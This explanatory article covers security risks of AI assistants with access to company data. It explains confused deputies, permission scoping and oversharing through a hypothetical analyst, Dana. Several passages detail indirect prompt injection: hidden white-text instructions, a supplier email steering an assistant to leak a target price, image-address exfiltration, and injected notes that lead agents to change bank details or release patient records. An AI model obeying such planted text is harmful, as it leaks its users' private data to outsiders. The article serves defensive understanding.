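# Security risks of AI assistants with broad access to private data: confused deputies, permission scoping and the limits of patching

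## How an AI assistant reads private data

AI assistants use a language model to answer requests by drawing on a person's or organisation's own data, such as email, files, chats, calendars and business records. Some can also call tools that send messages, save files or change records. Microsoft 365 Copilot and Google's Gemini in Workspace work this way, as does OpenAI's ChatGPT once a company connects it to its document stores. The main security risk of AI assistants is disclosure, because an assistant that can find and summarise almost anything can also show it to someone who has no right to see it.

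Microsoft reported 30 million paid Copilot users in mid-2026, up from 20 million a quarter earlier (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). In October the company gave no new total, but its chief executive said that daily users had grown more than fivefold in a year (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). The 30 million are people with a paid licence, some of whom may seldom use Copilot.

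In a hypothetical company, Dana is an analyst and Lee, the head of human resources, keeps a file on a restructuring that few colleagues know about. Anyone with Dana's address, including an outside supplier, can email her. An AI assistant could expose private data at this company in three ways, each of which needs a different fix. First, the assistant might be able to open Lee's file when Dana cannot, and use it to answer her. Second, Lee's folder might have been open to all staff for years without anyone noticing, so the assistant finds only what Dana could have opened herself. Third, the supplier might send an email whose text steers the assistant, while it works for Dana with her access, into sending her documents outside the company.

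### From the request to the screen

Dana types: "summarise what is new on the Q1 plan".

Before any search runs, the system has to establish who is asking, and it relies on Dana's existing sign-in to her work account. According to Microsoft's guide to Copilot's architecture, the usual checks apply, including multifactor authentication and Conditional Access. Multifactor authentication requires proof of identity beyond a password. Conditional Access lets an administrator set rules, such as blocking devices that fail the company's security policy. These checks establish that the request comes from Dana, but they don't verify who wrote the documents the assistant is about to read.

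The next step is retrieval, in which software searches stored data and places the passages it finds in the model's input. The search uses an index that the vendor's software builds in advance. Microsoft describes two kinds of matching in Copilot's index. Lexical matching looks for the words themselves. Semantic matching represents each passage as a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. The search then returns the passages nearest in meaning to the request. In Microsoft's example, a user wants to find the email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work, and the search also covers related words such as "elated" and "amazed". Dana therefore does not need to know a file's name or location, or even that the file exists.

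Copilot's indexes include one of the entire organisation's text files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, and a personal one of the user's own mailbox and documents. Unless an administrator has excluded Lee's site from search, the organisation-wide index includes the restructuring file, which may match Dana's request very well because the restructuring is part of what will happen in the first quarter. Closeness between vectors measures only relevance, so a separate check has to keep the file out of her results. Microsoft, in its security documentation for Copilot, calls the searches "security trimmed", meaning that they return only items the person asking already has permission to open.

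Suppose the search returns the plan, a chat in which two colleagues dispute its sales target, a calendar note, and the supplier's email about January deliveries. Software then combines passages from these with Dana's request and the vendor's standing instructions, and sends everything to the model. Together they form the context, which is all the text the model has when it writes an answer. The context rarely contains whole documents. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) says that when ChatGPT uses a file in a connected app, the model receives only the retrieved snippets. A paragraph from the plan may therefore reach the model without the cover page that marks the plan as a draft for the finance team.

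After the model writes its summary, other software processes it in a stage Microsoft calls post-processing. In Copilot, this stage includes further look-ups in the company's data, classifiers that screen the content, and checks for security, compliance and privacy. The application then shows Dana the answer.

Displaying an answer can send data out of the company. An answer can include formatting, such as links and image addresses, as well as text. When Dana's browser displays an answer containing an image address, it ordinarily requests the image from the server in that address immediately, without a click from her. If she clicks a link, the browser sends a request to the server in that link.

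### Whose permissions the search uses

A permission is a recorded rule that a given person or program may read or change a given item. Many permissions apply to a group, such as the finance team or all staff, and Dana gains access by belonging to that group. Permission to read an item is separate from permission to change it, which matters once an assistant can act as well as search.

Every search runs under an account, which determines how much the assistant can reach. Copilot uses the account of the person asking. It operates inside the company's tenant, the company's own section of Microsoft's cloud service, but Microsoft states that it cannot see the whole tenant because the signed-in user's permissions limit every search. Google makes the same commitment for Gemini, saying it retrieves only Workspace content that the user can already access. These are the vendors' descriptions of how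 their products should behave, and a software fault can still break the rule. The clear merit of the design is that an assistant working for Dana cannot open Lee's file if Dana cannot open it herself.

The alternative is a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person and may have access to far more than any one employee can read. ChatGPT can connect to Google Drive either way. OpenAI's *Google Drive app with sync* describes a self-service form, in which each employee signs in to Google and authorises ChatGPT to read their files. In the administrator-managed form, the company creates a service account with read-only access to the organisation's Drive, and nobody else has to do anything. Administrators with thousands of staff to connect therefore have a reason to prefer the second form.

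An assistant can use an account with such broad access without revealing every file to every user. OpenAI's system copies the permissions along with the files, including the lists of users and groups, and uses the copy to decide what each person may see. But the protection depends on that copy, which OpenAI refreshes every hour. If Lee removes Dana from a folder just after a refresh, the copy could still list her for most of an hour. Less can go wrong with permissions in the self-service form, since Google never gives ChatGPT a file that the employee could not open.

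The filter can also be missing altogether. OpenAI sells "workspace agents", assistants that one employee builds for a repeated task and shares with colleagues. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes two settings that the builder chooses between for each connected app. Either everyone who runs the agent signs in with their own account, or the agent serves everybody through a shared connection. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that agents in the chat program Slack generally have to use a shared connection, because Slack cannot pause a run while each person signs in.

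Suppose Lee builds such an agent to answer questions about annual leave, connects it to Lee's own Drive account, and adds it to a company-wide Slack channel. Dana asks it about the Q1 plan. The agent searches Drive as Lee, and Google checks only Lee's permissions, so it does not withhold the restructuring file. The agent has become a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. OpenAI warns that anyone who can use an agent may be able to reach data, or perform actions, as its creator. It lets builders limit what an agent may request from an app, but these limits do not filter what the app returns. For example, an agent that may not search email for the word "confidential" can still receive an email containing it.

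OpenAI advises using a service account for shared connections, with no more access than the job needs. A service account that can open only the leave policy is much safer here than Lee's personal account, because the risk arises when the account can open data that the person asking cannot.

In all of these arrangements, the credentials stay outside the model's context. OpenAI, for example, keeps access tokens, the digital keys to a connected account, in encrypted storage and never places them in the model's input, which makes it harder for an attacker to extract them through clever wording. But an attacker may not need the tokens if they can influence what the assistant does while the surrounding software uses them on Dana's behalf.

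### Instructions inside the data

Language models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, but emails and documents are also written in ordinary language. Indirect prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in content that a model reads, such as an email, which the model then follows. It is called "indirect" because the attacker is not the person using the assistant. Microsoft (2025), describing its defences, traces the problem to the step in which software joins outside text to the user's request, because the model can mistake part of that text for a legitimate instruction.

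Suppose the supplier's email about January deliveries ends with a line in white text on a white background, asking that any summary of the message finish with the word "marmalade". Dana cannot see the line, but the retrieval software reads the characters and ignores their colour, so the line enters the context with the rest of the email. If Dana's summary of the Q1 plan ends with "marmalade", the injection has succeeded. Nothing has leaked, but somebody outside the company has changed what the assistant does for her. White text is only one way to hide such a line, and the attack requires neither hidden text nor a special file format. Microsoft notes that a plain text file can contain an injection.

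To take data as well, the outsider needs an outbound channel, meaning any route by which data can leave the system. An image in a newsletter is a mild example. When Dana opens the newsletter, her mail program fetches a logo from the sender's server at an address ending in "issue=12", and the server logs that somebody opened issue 12. An image in an assistant's answer can work the same way, except that the address can end in any text. An injected instruction could tell the model to encode a sentence from the Q1 plan and put it there, and the browser would send it to the server when it loaded the image.

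Images are a convenient way to get data out because the user doesn't have to click anything. Microsoft lists other routes, including a link that sends the data when the user clicks it and a tool that can write to a public place, such as an open GitHub repository. A subtler method works if the outsider can observe whether the assistant has called a certain tool. An injected instruction can make the call depend on some private fact, so whether the call happens reveals the answer to one yes-or-no question.

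Microsoft points out that an injected instruction reaches only what the user can reach, and counts this as containment. If the permissions on the restructuring file are correct, a supplier who emails Dana cannot get it through her assistant. The limit gives much less protection to what Dana reads for work, which may well include the prices that rival suppliers have quoted. The supplier could also email Lee, who has permission to read the file.

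### Many sources in one context

Before assistants, Dana opened these items one at a time. The supplier's message was in her mail program and the plan was in a word processor, and text in one had no effect on the other unless she copied it across. Assistants remove that separation on purpose, because a summary of "what is new" is useful only if it draws on everything. Google's Workspace Intelligence, for example, combines material from Gmail, Drive, Calendar and Chat, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s Workspace Intelligence promises privacy while running on your data* (2026).

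Permission checks do not restore the separation, because they determine only whether Dana may read each item, and she may read both the supplier's email and the plan. They contain no rule about whether the email may influence what happens to the plan once both are in the context. The model doesn't enforce such a rule either. Developers can put markers around outside text and instruct the model to obey nothing between them, as Microsoft does. But Microsoft classes the technique as probabilistic, which means that it makes an attack less likely to work without guaranteeing that it will fail. By contrast, a file system that denies Dana access to Lee's folder will do so however she words the request.

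Mixing sources can expose private data even without an attacker. The summary that Dana receives may put the supplier's delivery dates next to the profit margins from the plan. If she forwards it to the supplier to confirm the dates, she also discloses the margins, although she would never have attached the plan itself. Copilot partly addresses this with sensitivity labels, marks such as "Confidential" that other software can use to restrict how people handle a file. Microsoft says that Copilot's answers automatically inherit the labels of the files they draw from, but this helps only if someone has labelled those files.

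The mixing extends to software from other companies. ChatGPT lets outside developers offer apps that run inside a conversation, and all the connected apps share one context with the user and with each other. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) identifies an attack that follows from this sharing, called cross-app context poisoning, in which injected text stays in the conversation and takes effect later through a different app. Dana might use the supplier's ordering app in the morning and, in the same conversation, ask a document app about the Q1 plan in the afternoon. Text from the ordering app would still be in the context when the document app runs. ChatGPT had 122 such apps in December 2025 and 888 by May 2026.

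## The confused deputy and its two forms in AI assistants

The term "confused deputy" comes from an accident with a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. Norm Hardy (1988) recalled in *The Confused Deputy* that it happened around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept its Fortran compiler in a system directory, SYSX. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to any file in the directory where it was stored. That directory also held the billing records, in (SYSX)BILL. A customer learned the name of this file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. The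 operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

In Hardy's account, the compiler's job did not involve the billing file, and it could write to that file only because its license covered the whole directory. Some retellings, including UT Austin's university lecture *Confused Deputy*, make the file part of the compiler's job. A license to write only to (SYSX)STAT within SYSX would have protected the billing file, but a customer could still have named (SYSX)STAT and destroyed the statistics.

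Hardy also rejected the checks programmers might add to the compiler. The compiler could refuse any file outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Refusing everything in SYSX would block people with legitimate access to that directory. Refusing only (SYSX)BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update the rule for each new one. The code for debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it but became wrong when the compiler received the license.

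He traced the failure to the compiler's two sources of authority. The customer let it write to the customer's files, and the license let it write in SYSX. It should have used only the customer's authority for debugging output, but it had no way to tell the operating system which authority a request relied on. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between the two. With it, the request to open (SYSX)BILL on the customer's authority would have failed. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the call did not cover rights other than file access.

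### Ambient authority and capabilities

The compiler's license is an example of ambient authority, which is access that applies to everything a program does, no matter who prompted the action. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), by the security company Semgrep, credits the term to Mark Miller and Dean Tribble. Most permission systems work this way. They keep a list of who may use each file and check whether the program or person making a request is on it, without considering the reason for the request.

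Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference to a resource that also carries the right to use it. A file name only identifies a file, so the system has to decide separately whether to allow access. Capabilities remove that step, because nobody can refer to a file without already having the right to use it. The UT Austin lecture gives the example of a file descriptor, the handle a program receives when it opens a file.

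In a capability system, Tymshare would have given the compiler a capability to the statistics file when it installed the program. The customer would have passed the compiler another capability, for the debugging output file. The compiler would then have used the matching capability to write each kind of output. A customer who knew the name (SYSX)BILL could not have used it to make the compiler write to that file, because the customer would have had no capability to the file to pass on.

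In a reply to Miller (2026), in *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, Alan Karp, who works on capabilities, defined a confused deputy as one that "uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." He added that people often mistake the problem for a bug in the deputy or a lack of input checks.

### The two forms at Dana's company

In the excess-access case, the assistant can read files that the person asking cannot, and uses that access to answer that person. Dana's company runs an assistant for questions about pay and benefits on a service account that can open Lee's files. Dana asks what analysts with five years' experience earn. The assistant retrieves Lee's salary spreadsheet and replies with three colleagues' names and salaries. The service account corresponds to the compiler's license, and the spreadsheet to the billing file. Tymshare's customer had to find out a file name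 first, but Dana only had to ask a question, and could do so without meaning any harm.

The security company Quarkslab built a small medical assistant to demonstrate the fault. Its tool for fetching records accepted a patient number from the model and returned that patient's history without checking who had signed in. A tester signed in as patient 1, asked for another patient's history and got it. The engineers then instructed the model to access only the signed-in patient's records, and the same request failed. But when the tester supplied a web page with a hidden comment asking for patient 2's history "for the study", the assistant again returned the record. Changing the tool to compare the patient number with the signed-in user stopped the attack, even with the original, weaker instructions. A newer model than the one used, Claude 3 Haiku, might well have ignored the comment, but without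 the check the tool would still have returned the record for any patient number the model supplied.

The same fault can affect actions. According to Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026), Meta disabled a support assistant that could reset passwords for Instagram accounts. Such an assistant must be able to reset anyone's password, so the danger is that it will do so for someone who does not own the account.

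In the outsider-instruction case, the assistant has only its user's access but follows instructions that an outsider placed in text it reads. This time Dana's assistant runs under her own account and cannot open Lee's files. The supplier sends an email about January deliveries that includes an instruction for any assistant handling the message to look up the contract's target price in the Q1 plan and include it in the reply. Dana asks her assistant to answer the day's routine supplier mail. The assistant follows the instruction, and Dana's permissions allow it both to open the plan and to send the reply, so the supplier learns how much the company is willing to pay.

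An attacker can misuse an AI agent without any failure in the permission system. In the SC Media article *After the identity fix*, engineer Nik Kale gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarize a PDF. Hidden text in the PDF makes the agent change a customer's email address to the attacker's and trigger a password reset. All the credentials are valid and each tool call passes its checks, although the user never asked for the change.

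At Tymshare, the person who ran the program also misused it. In Dana's case, the attacker is someone who wrote a letter her assistant happened to read, and Dana, who runs the assistant, is the victim.

### A formal condition and what it leaves out

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define a confused deputy with a set R of permitted accesses. If (Dana, plan) is in R, Dana may open the plan. A confused-deputy attack occurs when an agent accesses a target for a user and

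(user, target) ∉ R while (agent, target) ∈ R.

The condition holds when the user is not allowed to access the target but the agent is. In the paper's example, a user without access to the human resources database asks for all employee salaries and gets them from an agent that has access. Dana's question about pay is the same kind of case. The condition does not cover the supplier's email, because Dana is allowed to read the Q1 plan.

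In the supplier's email case, data from the target reaches a recipient r who is not allowed to read it, so (r, target) ∉ R. The same condition holds in the excess-access case, where the recipient is Dana herself.

| Case | Target | May Dana read it? | May the assistant read it? | Recipient r | May r read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess access | Salary spreadsheet | No | Yes | Dana | No |
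| Outsider instruction | Q1 plan | Yes | Yes | Supplier | No |

The recipient condition needs one exception, for sharing chosen by someone with the right to share the data. Dana may decide for good reasons to send the supplier a page of the plan, even though R would not list the supplier as a reader of it beforehand. In the attack, the email came from Dana's account, but she had not chosen to disclose the price. The condition covers only disclosure. When injected text changes a record, as in Kale's example, the fault is that the party behind the text had no right to make that change.

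Only one definition in the framework has this gap, because Siu and colleagues treat the supplier's kind of attack under other headings. Their "data isolation" rule requires permission for every flow from a source to a destination, which is close to the recipient condition. They define indirect prompt injection as a case in which an unauthenticated source supplied the instruction and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. The second requirement is meant to let an assistant follow a recipe from a website when its user wants the dish.

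It also creates a difficulty. In the paper's example, a recipe page tells a cooking assistant which payment card to use. The paper's discussion of sources counts this as a violation, although paying does serve the task of ordering ingredients. But its combined definition of a secure action accepts an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task, so that part of the definition would allow the assistant to use the card. The supplier could exploit such a rule by asking for something that looks like part of answering the mail.

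*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives a different definition, which it applies to Hardy's compiler. A user who lacks a privilege sends a request to a deputy that has it, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. This definition has the same gap if Dana is the user. Treating the supplier as the "user" and the email as the request would close the gap, but the definition would then also cover harmless events. For example, an honest email that mentions an order number could lead the assistant to open the order file, which the supplier may not read, while preparing a summary for Dana alone. This would meet every part of the definition even though nothing had leaked.

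Authors also use the term differently. Siu and colleagues reserve "confused deputy" for excess access, while *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies it to the outsider-instruction case, in which injected content manipulates an agent into using its legitimate authority for an attacker. Two security products could therefore both be sold as protection against confused deputies and share no safeguards. For example, a check on Dana's permissions would keep Lee's spreadsheet out of her answers but would not protect against the supplier's email.

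### Injection, stolen credentials and privilege escalation

Prompt injection is one way to confuse a deputy, but either can occur without the other. Quarkslab's tester first got the other patient's record simply by asking for it, without any injection. The hidden "marmalade" line was a successful injection, but it didn't let the supplier use Dana's access to files. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, class injection as a variant of the confused deputy in which the assistant acts on outside content with the user's authority. They recommend separately tracking who passed authority to whom and where each piece of content came from. An inbox belongs in both records because the assistant needs permission to read it and outsiders can write to it.

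A thief who copies Dana's access token can use it from another computer without involving her assistant, and the company can stop this by cancelling the token. The supplier never has a token, so cancelling Dana's and issuing a new one would achieve little. The assistant would use the new one when it next read the email. In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, Bucci, Caballero and Karp argue that delegated authority fails when it is acted on, not when it is granted. This fits Dana's case well, because she was right to give the assistant access to her files.

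In ordinary privilege escalation, someone gains permissions of their own. If Dana used a software fault to add herself to the human resources group, she could open the salary spreadsheet directly, and the group's membership list would show her name. When an assistant reads the spreadsheet for her, nobody's permissions change, so an auditor who looked only at the permission records would find nothing unusual.

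*Delegation Without Trust* has a separate category for injected content that makes an agent acquire or use permissions beyond those its task requires. In practice, this category is hard to distinguish from the outsider-instruction case, because an assistant with all of Dana's access nearly always has more access than any single task requires. For example, it does not need the target price to answer a question about deliveries.

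### Whether capabilities work for a language model

Hardy's compiler followed fixed rules. Its programmers would have written one instruction that sent statistics through the compiler's own capability and another that sent debugging output through the customer's. No file name supplied by a customer could change which capability each instruction used. An assistant has no equivalent code. If it properly holds one capability to read the Q1 plan and another to email the supplier, whether it uses them together depends on how the model interprets the text in its context.

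For this reason some authors doubt that the classical remedy is enough. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, object that passing an unforgeable reference assumes the deputy can reliably tell instructions from data, which a language model cannot do. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". He accepts that engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, but argues that with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

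Semgrep instead proposes that agents request capabilities for a single task. An agent that has to summarise quarterly reports would receive permission to read one folder for five minutes. If a report contained an instruction to delete all files, the server would refuse because the agent has no capability to delete. This is safer than giving an assistant every permission its user has, but the example is easy because summarising never requires deletion. An instruction to leak the report's figures by putting them in an image address would need only the read access the agent already has and an application that loads images.

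*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) tested how much such limits achieve by running agents on seL4, a small operating-system kernel that controls all access through capabilities. The tests used 249 attack cases, each run three times, in simulated banking and Slack environments from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants an attacker's instructions in the data an agent's tools return. Attacks succeeded 48% of the time when the agent could call every function, and 7% of the time when it had capabilities only for the functions its task needed. The model was given the same list of functions in both conditions, so the difference came from the kernel refusing calls.

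The model was GPT-4o mini, which is old and easily misled, so Alhindi also replaced it with a script that made every call the attacker wanted. The kernel still stopped 181 of 248 attacks. This is better evidence that the limits would help with other models, because it does not depend on how readily a model follows injected text. Both tests used best-case permissions. Alhindi took them from the benchmark's own solution to each task, whereas a company would usually have to grant permissions before knowing what Dana will ask. The limits may also cause agents to complete fewer tasks. Without any attack, agents completed 58% of tasks under the limits and 68% without them. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks the test could easily have missed a real loss.

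Every attack that got past the limits used only functions that the task required. About half of the successful attacks on the model used the function for sending money, which the agent needed to pay a bill. The agent's permission to use that function didn't restrict who received the money, so the attacks could make the attacker the recipient.

Another of Alhindi's experiments, in which a team of agents processed supplier invoices, resembles Dana's situation. One agent could read email but not change bank details, while a coordinating agent could change bank details but not read email. An email from a supplier's usual address contained a genuine invoice and a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank details. In 23 of 40 runs the agents passed the note to the coordinator, and in 7 the coordinator made the change. The kernel did not intervene because the agents were allowed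 to send each other messages. Alhindi then replaced the email-reading agent with a simple program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier, and the note reached no agent in 40 further runs.

Capabilities can also specify the destination. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor outside the model that checks each action against a grant, which lists who may act, for what purpose, on which labelled data, with which operations, and to which destinations. An agent that passes work to another agent can hand on no more rights than it has. In the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Authorising Autonomous Agents at Scale*, Karp illustrates the need for this limit with an army in which orders pass down the ranks until a private has permission to launch nuclear weapons. In *DelegateGuard*'s tests with injected instructions, two models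 proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 cases, and the monitor blocked all of them. In a separate study of 90 longer runs, the monitor reduced the leakage rate from 0.844 to 0.20 without preventing any task from being completed.

Tran-Truong and colleagues also prove that a monitor cannot prevent leaks to a destination that is both authorised and visible to outsiders if it does not examine the content or quantity of what an agent sends. If Dana asked her assistant to send the supplier its delivery dates from the Q1 plan, the grant would have to allow data labelled "Q1 plan" to go to the supplier's address. An email with the dates and an email with the target price would then have the same label, operation and destination, so the monitor must allow both or refuse both. Separate labels for the dates and the price would solve this particular problem if someone had applied them.

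Capabilities limit what a deputy can reach and let it show whose authority it is using for each action. Hardy's problem required the second function, and Karp says that limiting a program to the permissions it needs has nothing to do with the confused deputy. Alhindi's experiments show the benefit of limiting access, but they do not show a model using the right authority for the right purpose. When payments went to attackers, the model had failed to do this.

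This hardly matters in the excess-access case, because limiting the pay assistant to Dana's own access is enough, however badly the model behaves. The outsider-instruction case is harder because Dana wants her assistant to use both the plan and the email.

The word "capability" adds to the confusion because it is also part of the name of CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design against prompt injection. Miller, replying to Karp (2025), in *Capabilities and prompt injection*, pointed out that CaMeL's capabilities are tags recording where data came from and who may read it. He thought the tags were useful, but closer to information-flow control than to what Hardy meant by capabilities.

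The nearest equivalent to Hardy's remedy may be a rule that David C takes from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. The supplier's email could then make the assistant do only what the supplier could do directly, just as Tymshare's customer could have passed on only capabilities the customer had. But to answer Dana's request for everything new on the Q1 plan, her assistant needs both the email and the plan. Under this rule it would lose access to the plan as soon as it opened the email, and Dana would have to combine the two herself.

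## Oversharing: access that nobody meant to grant

Dana could also learn about the restructuring from an assistant that correctly enforces her permissions and so is not a confused deputy. Suppose Lee's predecessor set up a human resources site and let all staff read it because it held the leave policy. Lee creates a folder there and saves the restructuring file in it, assuming that only human resources staff will look. The folder inherits the site's permissions, as new SharePoint folders normally do, so all staff can read the file. When Dana asks her assistant to help write her goals for the first quarter, its search finds the file, and the permission check passes because she is allowed to read it. The assistant then suggests that she plan around her job ending in February.

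This is oversharing, where permissions let people open items that nobody intended them to see. In the notation of the previous section, the pair (Dana, restructuring file) is in R by mistake. Microsoft lists three common sources of oversharing: public links, groups with too much access, and broken inheritance, in which a folder stops following its site's permissions. Lee's folder was overshared even though inheritance worked as designed.

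The file's permissions let every employee open it, but Lee meant for only the directors to read it. For years this did no harm, because an employee would have had to browse to the right folder and guess which file was worth opening, and nobody did.

Lawyers call this kind of protection practical obscurity. The US Supreme Court used the phrase in 1989, in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee*, when it allowed the FBI to withhold its summary of a man's criminal record from journalists. Much of the information was already in public files, but the court thought records scattered across courthouses and police stations were very different from a single summary of them.

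*A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) quotes Michael Bargury making a similar point about companies. He says the designers of permission systems assumed "enough friction would deter overly curious humans", whereas AI agents do not get frustrated or tired. Dana's case goes a little further, because she was not being overly curious. She asked about her own goals, and a search that matches by meaning returned a file she had never thought to look for.

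### How much evidence there is

Microsoft limits Copilot to what the user may already view, but this does not prevent oversharing. According to John, the company calls it one of the most common risks in a Copilot rollout. In a November 2026 post announcing tools to address oversharing, Microsoft listed it among the risks that boards see as the biggest obstacles to adopting AI. Microsoft has little reason to invent a problem that slows its own sales, so the admission is good evidence that oversharing is real. But the company gives no figure for how common it is, and it blames customers' settings.

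Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, told John that the company had seen "many cases" of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had access to it. He gave no count and named no companies. Zenity sells software for monitoring AI agents and raised $125 million in August 2026, so he has a commercial interest in the problem. His description would also fit the excess-access case, in which the agent can read more than the employee. A consultant's fictional comic sketch prompted the article. In it, "Brenda" asks Copilot for help with her goals and learns that she is losing her job.

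*Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reported that two-thirds of organisations in a CoreView survey had delayed or cancelled Copilot because it might expose confidential data. CoreView sells software for managing Microsoft 365, and its survey measures how worried security leaders are rather than how many files their staff can open by mistake.

None of this evidence measures the rate of overshared files, and all of it comes from companies that sell assistants or tools to control them. An independent rate would be hard to produce. Software can count the files that all staff may open, but that count includes files everyone is supposed to read, such as the leave policy. To separate the leave policy from the restructuring file, researchers would have to ask the owners what they intended. A percentage from a scan alone therefore measures broad access, only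 some of which is a mistake. Researchers would also need a company's permission records, which vendors of scanning software see in the course of their business.

### Whether the assistant or the permissions are at fault

Petri's *Copilot Didn't Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* argues that permissions are to blame. The assistant shows Dana only what the company allows her to view, so if she sees something she shouldn't, the company set her permissions wrongly. The article calls this "a data management failure" rather than a bug.

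The first premise is true in this example. The second is true only in a formal sense, since nobody decided that Dana should read about the restructuring. She could read the file because of a choice Lee's predecessor made about the leave policy. The conclusion also assumes that only permissions protected the file. Suppose it had been open to all staff for four years, but nobody outside human resources had found it. The company turns on the assistant on Monday, and by Tuesday Dana knows about her job. The permissions were the same on both days, so they can't by themselves explain why she found out when she did.

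The argument for blaming the assistant is that companies relied on obscurity as well as permissions, the assistant removed the obscurity, and whoever removes a protection ought to replace it or at least give a warning. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, calls the lack of guardrails when Copilot launched "staggering". Microsoft now warns customers and publishes a plan for finding and fixing oversharing in stages, with an optional pilot before the main deployment.

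This argument also has a weakness, because ordinary search had already made files easier to find. Dana would probably have found this one by typing "restructuring" into SharePoint's search box. Nor did obscurity protect Lee from an employee determined to look, who was the person Lee had most reason to worry about.

The permission still needs correcting, because turning off the assistant would leave the file open to anyone with a browser. But the company turned on the assistant before checking what it would find, and that decision caused Tuesday's disclosure. Petri advises administrators to keep Copilot away from obviously risky areas first, then look for less obvious mistakes.

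For the first step, Microsoft provides Restricted Content Discovery, which hides chosen SharePoint sites from Copilot. Every customer with Copilot licences can use it, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). In effect, the site becomes obscure again, but Dana keeps her permission, so she could still open the restructuring file if a colleague sent her the link. For the second step, an administrator can ask Microsoft's SharePoint Admin Agent for a prioritised list of overshared sites, but someone who knows what the files are for still has to go through it.

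### What the permission record leaves out

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain what went wrong when Dana was allowed to read the file. In this theory, which she set out at length in *Privacy in Context* (2010), privacy means that information flows according to the norms of its setting. She describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. A doctor may properly send a patient's test results to a specialist in confidence, but sending the same results to the patient's employer would breach the norms.

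Lee tells the directors about planned job losses on the understanding that they will keep the information confidential until the company announces it. The assistant's answer breaches those terms by giving the information to someone else. SharePoint's permission record covers only who may open the item and what they may do with it, so the record can be correct even when an answer breaches the terms on which Lee shared the information.

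On this view, the information reached nobody who shouldn't have had it during the four years when the file was open but nobody had found it. The broad permission created a risk, and the assistant's answer turned it into a breach. This fits the example better than either side's account of who was to blame, because it explains both why the permission needed correcting all along and why the assistant's answer made things worse.

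The theory is less helpful when people disagree about the norms. Dana has a strong interest in knowing that her job is ending, and she might say that the secrecy serves only the company. Nissenbaum favors existing norms by default but lets a new flow of information override them if it better serves the purposes of the setting. Someone who thinks the company should tell its staff earlier could still object to Dana finding out this way, since the file may be a draft that the directors later reject. Software cannot settle such a disagreement, and it can apply a norm only after someone has written it as a rule.

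### Facts that no document states

Fixing the permissions on Lee's file might not keep its contents from Dana. Several items she is allowed to read can together reveal something that none of them states, a problem known as aggregation.

Suppose Dana is one of four analysts. The team's budget, which she helps to prepare, shows monthly pay of $16,500 until February and $12,000 from March. The company's pay scale, open to all staff, gives $4,000 a month for grade 3 and $4,500 for grade 4. The staff directory lists three analysts at grade 3 and one, Dana, at grade 4. The current figure checks out:

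3 × $4,000 + $4,500 = $16,500.

The budget then falls by $4,500, which is Dana's pay and matches no other analyst's. If she asks the assistant what will change for her team in the first quarter, it could retrieve all three documents and tell her that her job ends in February.

Dana could have done this sum herself, just as she could have browsed to Lee's folder, but it would have taken more effort. She would have had to suspect something and know which three documents to compare. The assistant's conclusion may also be wrong. The company might be moving Dana to another team whose budget she has not seen, and the assistant would then have told her about a dismissal that nobody planned.

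Permissions handle this badly because they apply to individual items, and the conclusion comes from combining several. Each of the three owners had a good reason to let Dana read their document. Reviewing every combination in advance is impractical beyond a handful of documents, because three documents can combine in seven ways, counting each one alone, and thirty can combine in more than a billion. The company could instead show pay only as a department total, which would hide Dana's salary among many others but make the budget less useful to the people who prepare it.

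### Labels and data loss prevention rules

A company can add a second layer of protection that does not depend on who may open a file. Someone marks the file with a sensitivity label, and an administrator writes a data loss prevention rule, which blocks certain uses of sensitive data. Microsoft's example is a rule that stops Copilot from summarising files labelled "Highly Confidential".

A file's confidentiality label is separate from any rule governing how Copilot handles files with that label, and people easily confuse the two. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns administrators that a file can be labelled "Highly Confidential" even when no Copilot rule checks for that label. Purview is Microsoft's set of data protection tools, and DLP stands for data loss prevention.

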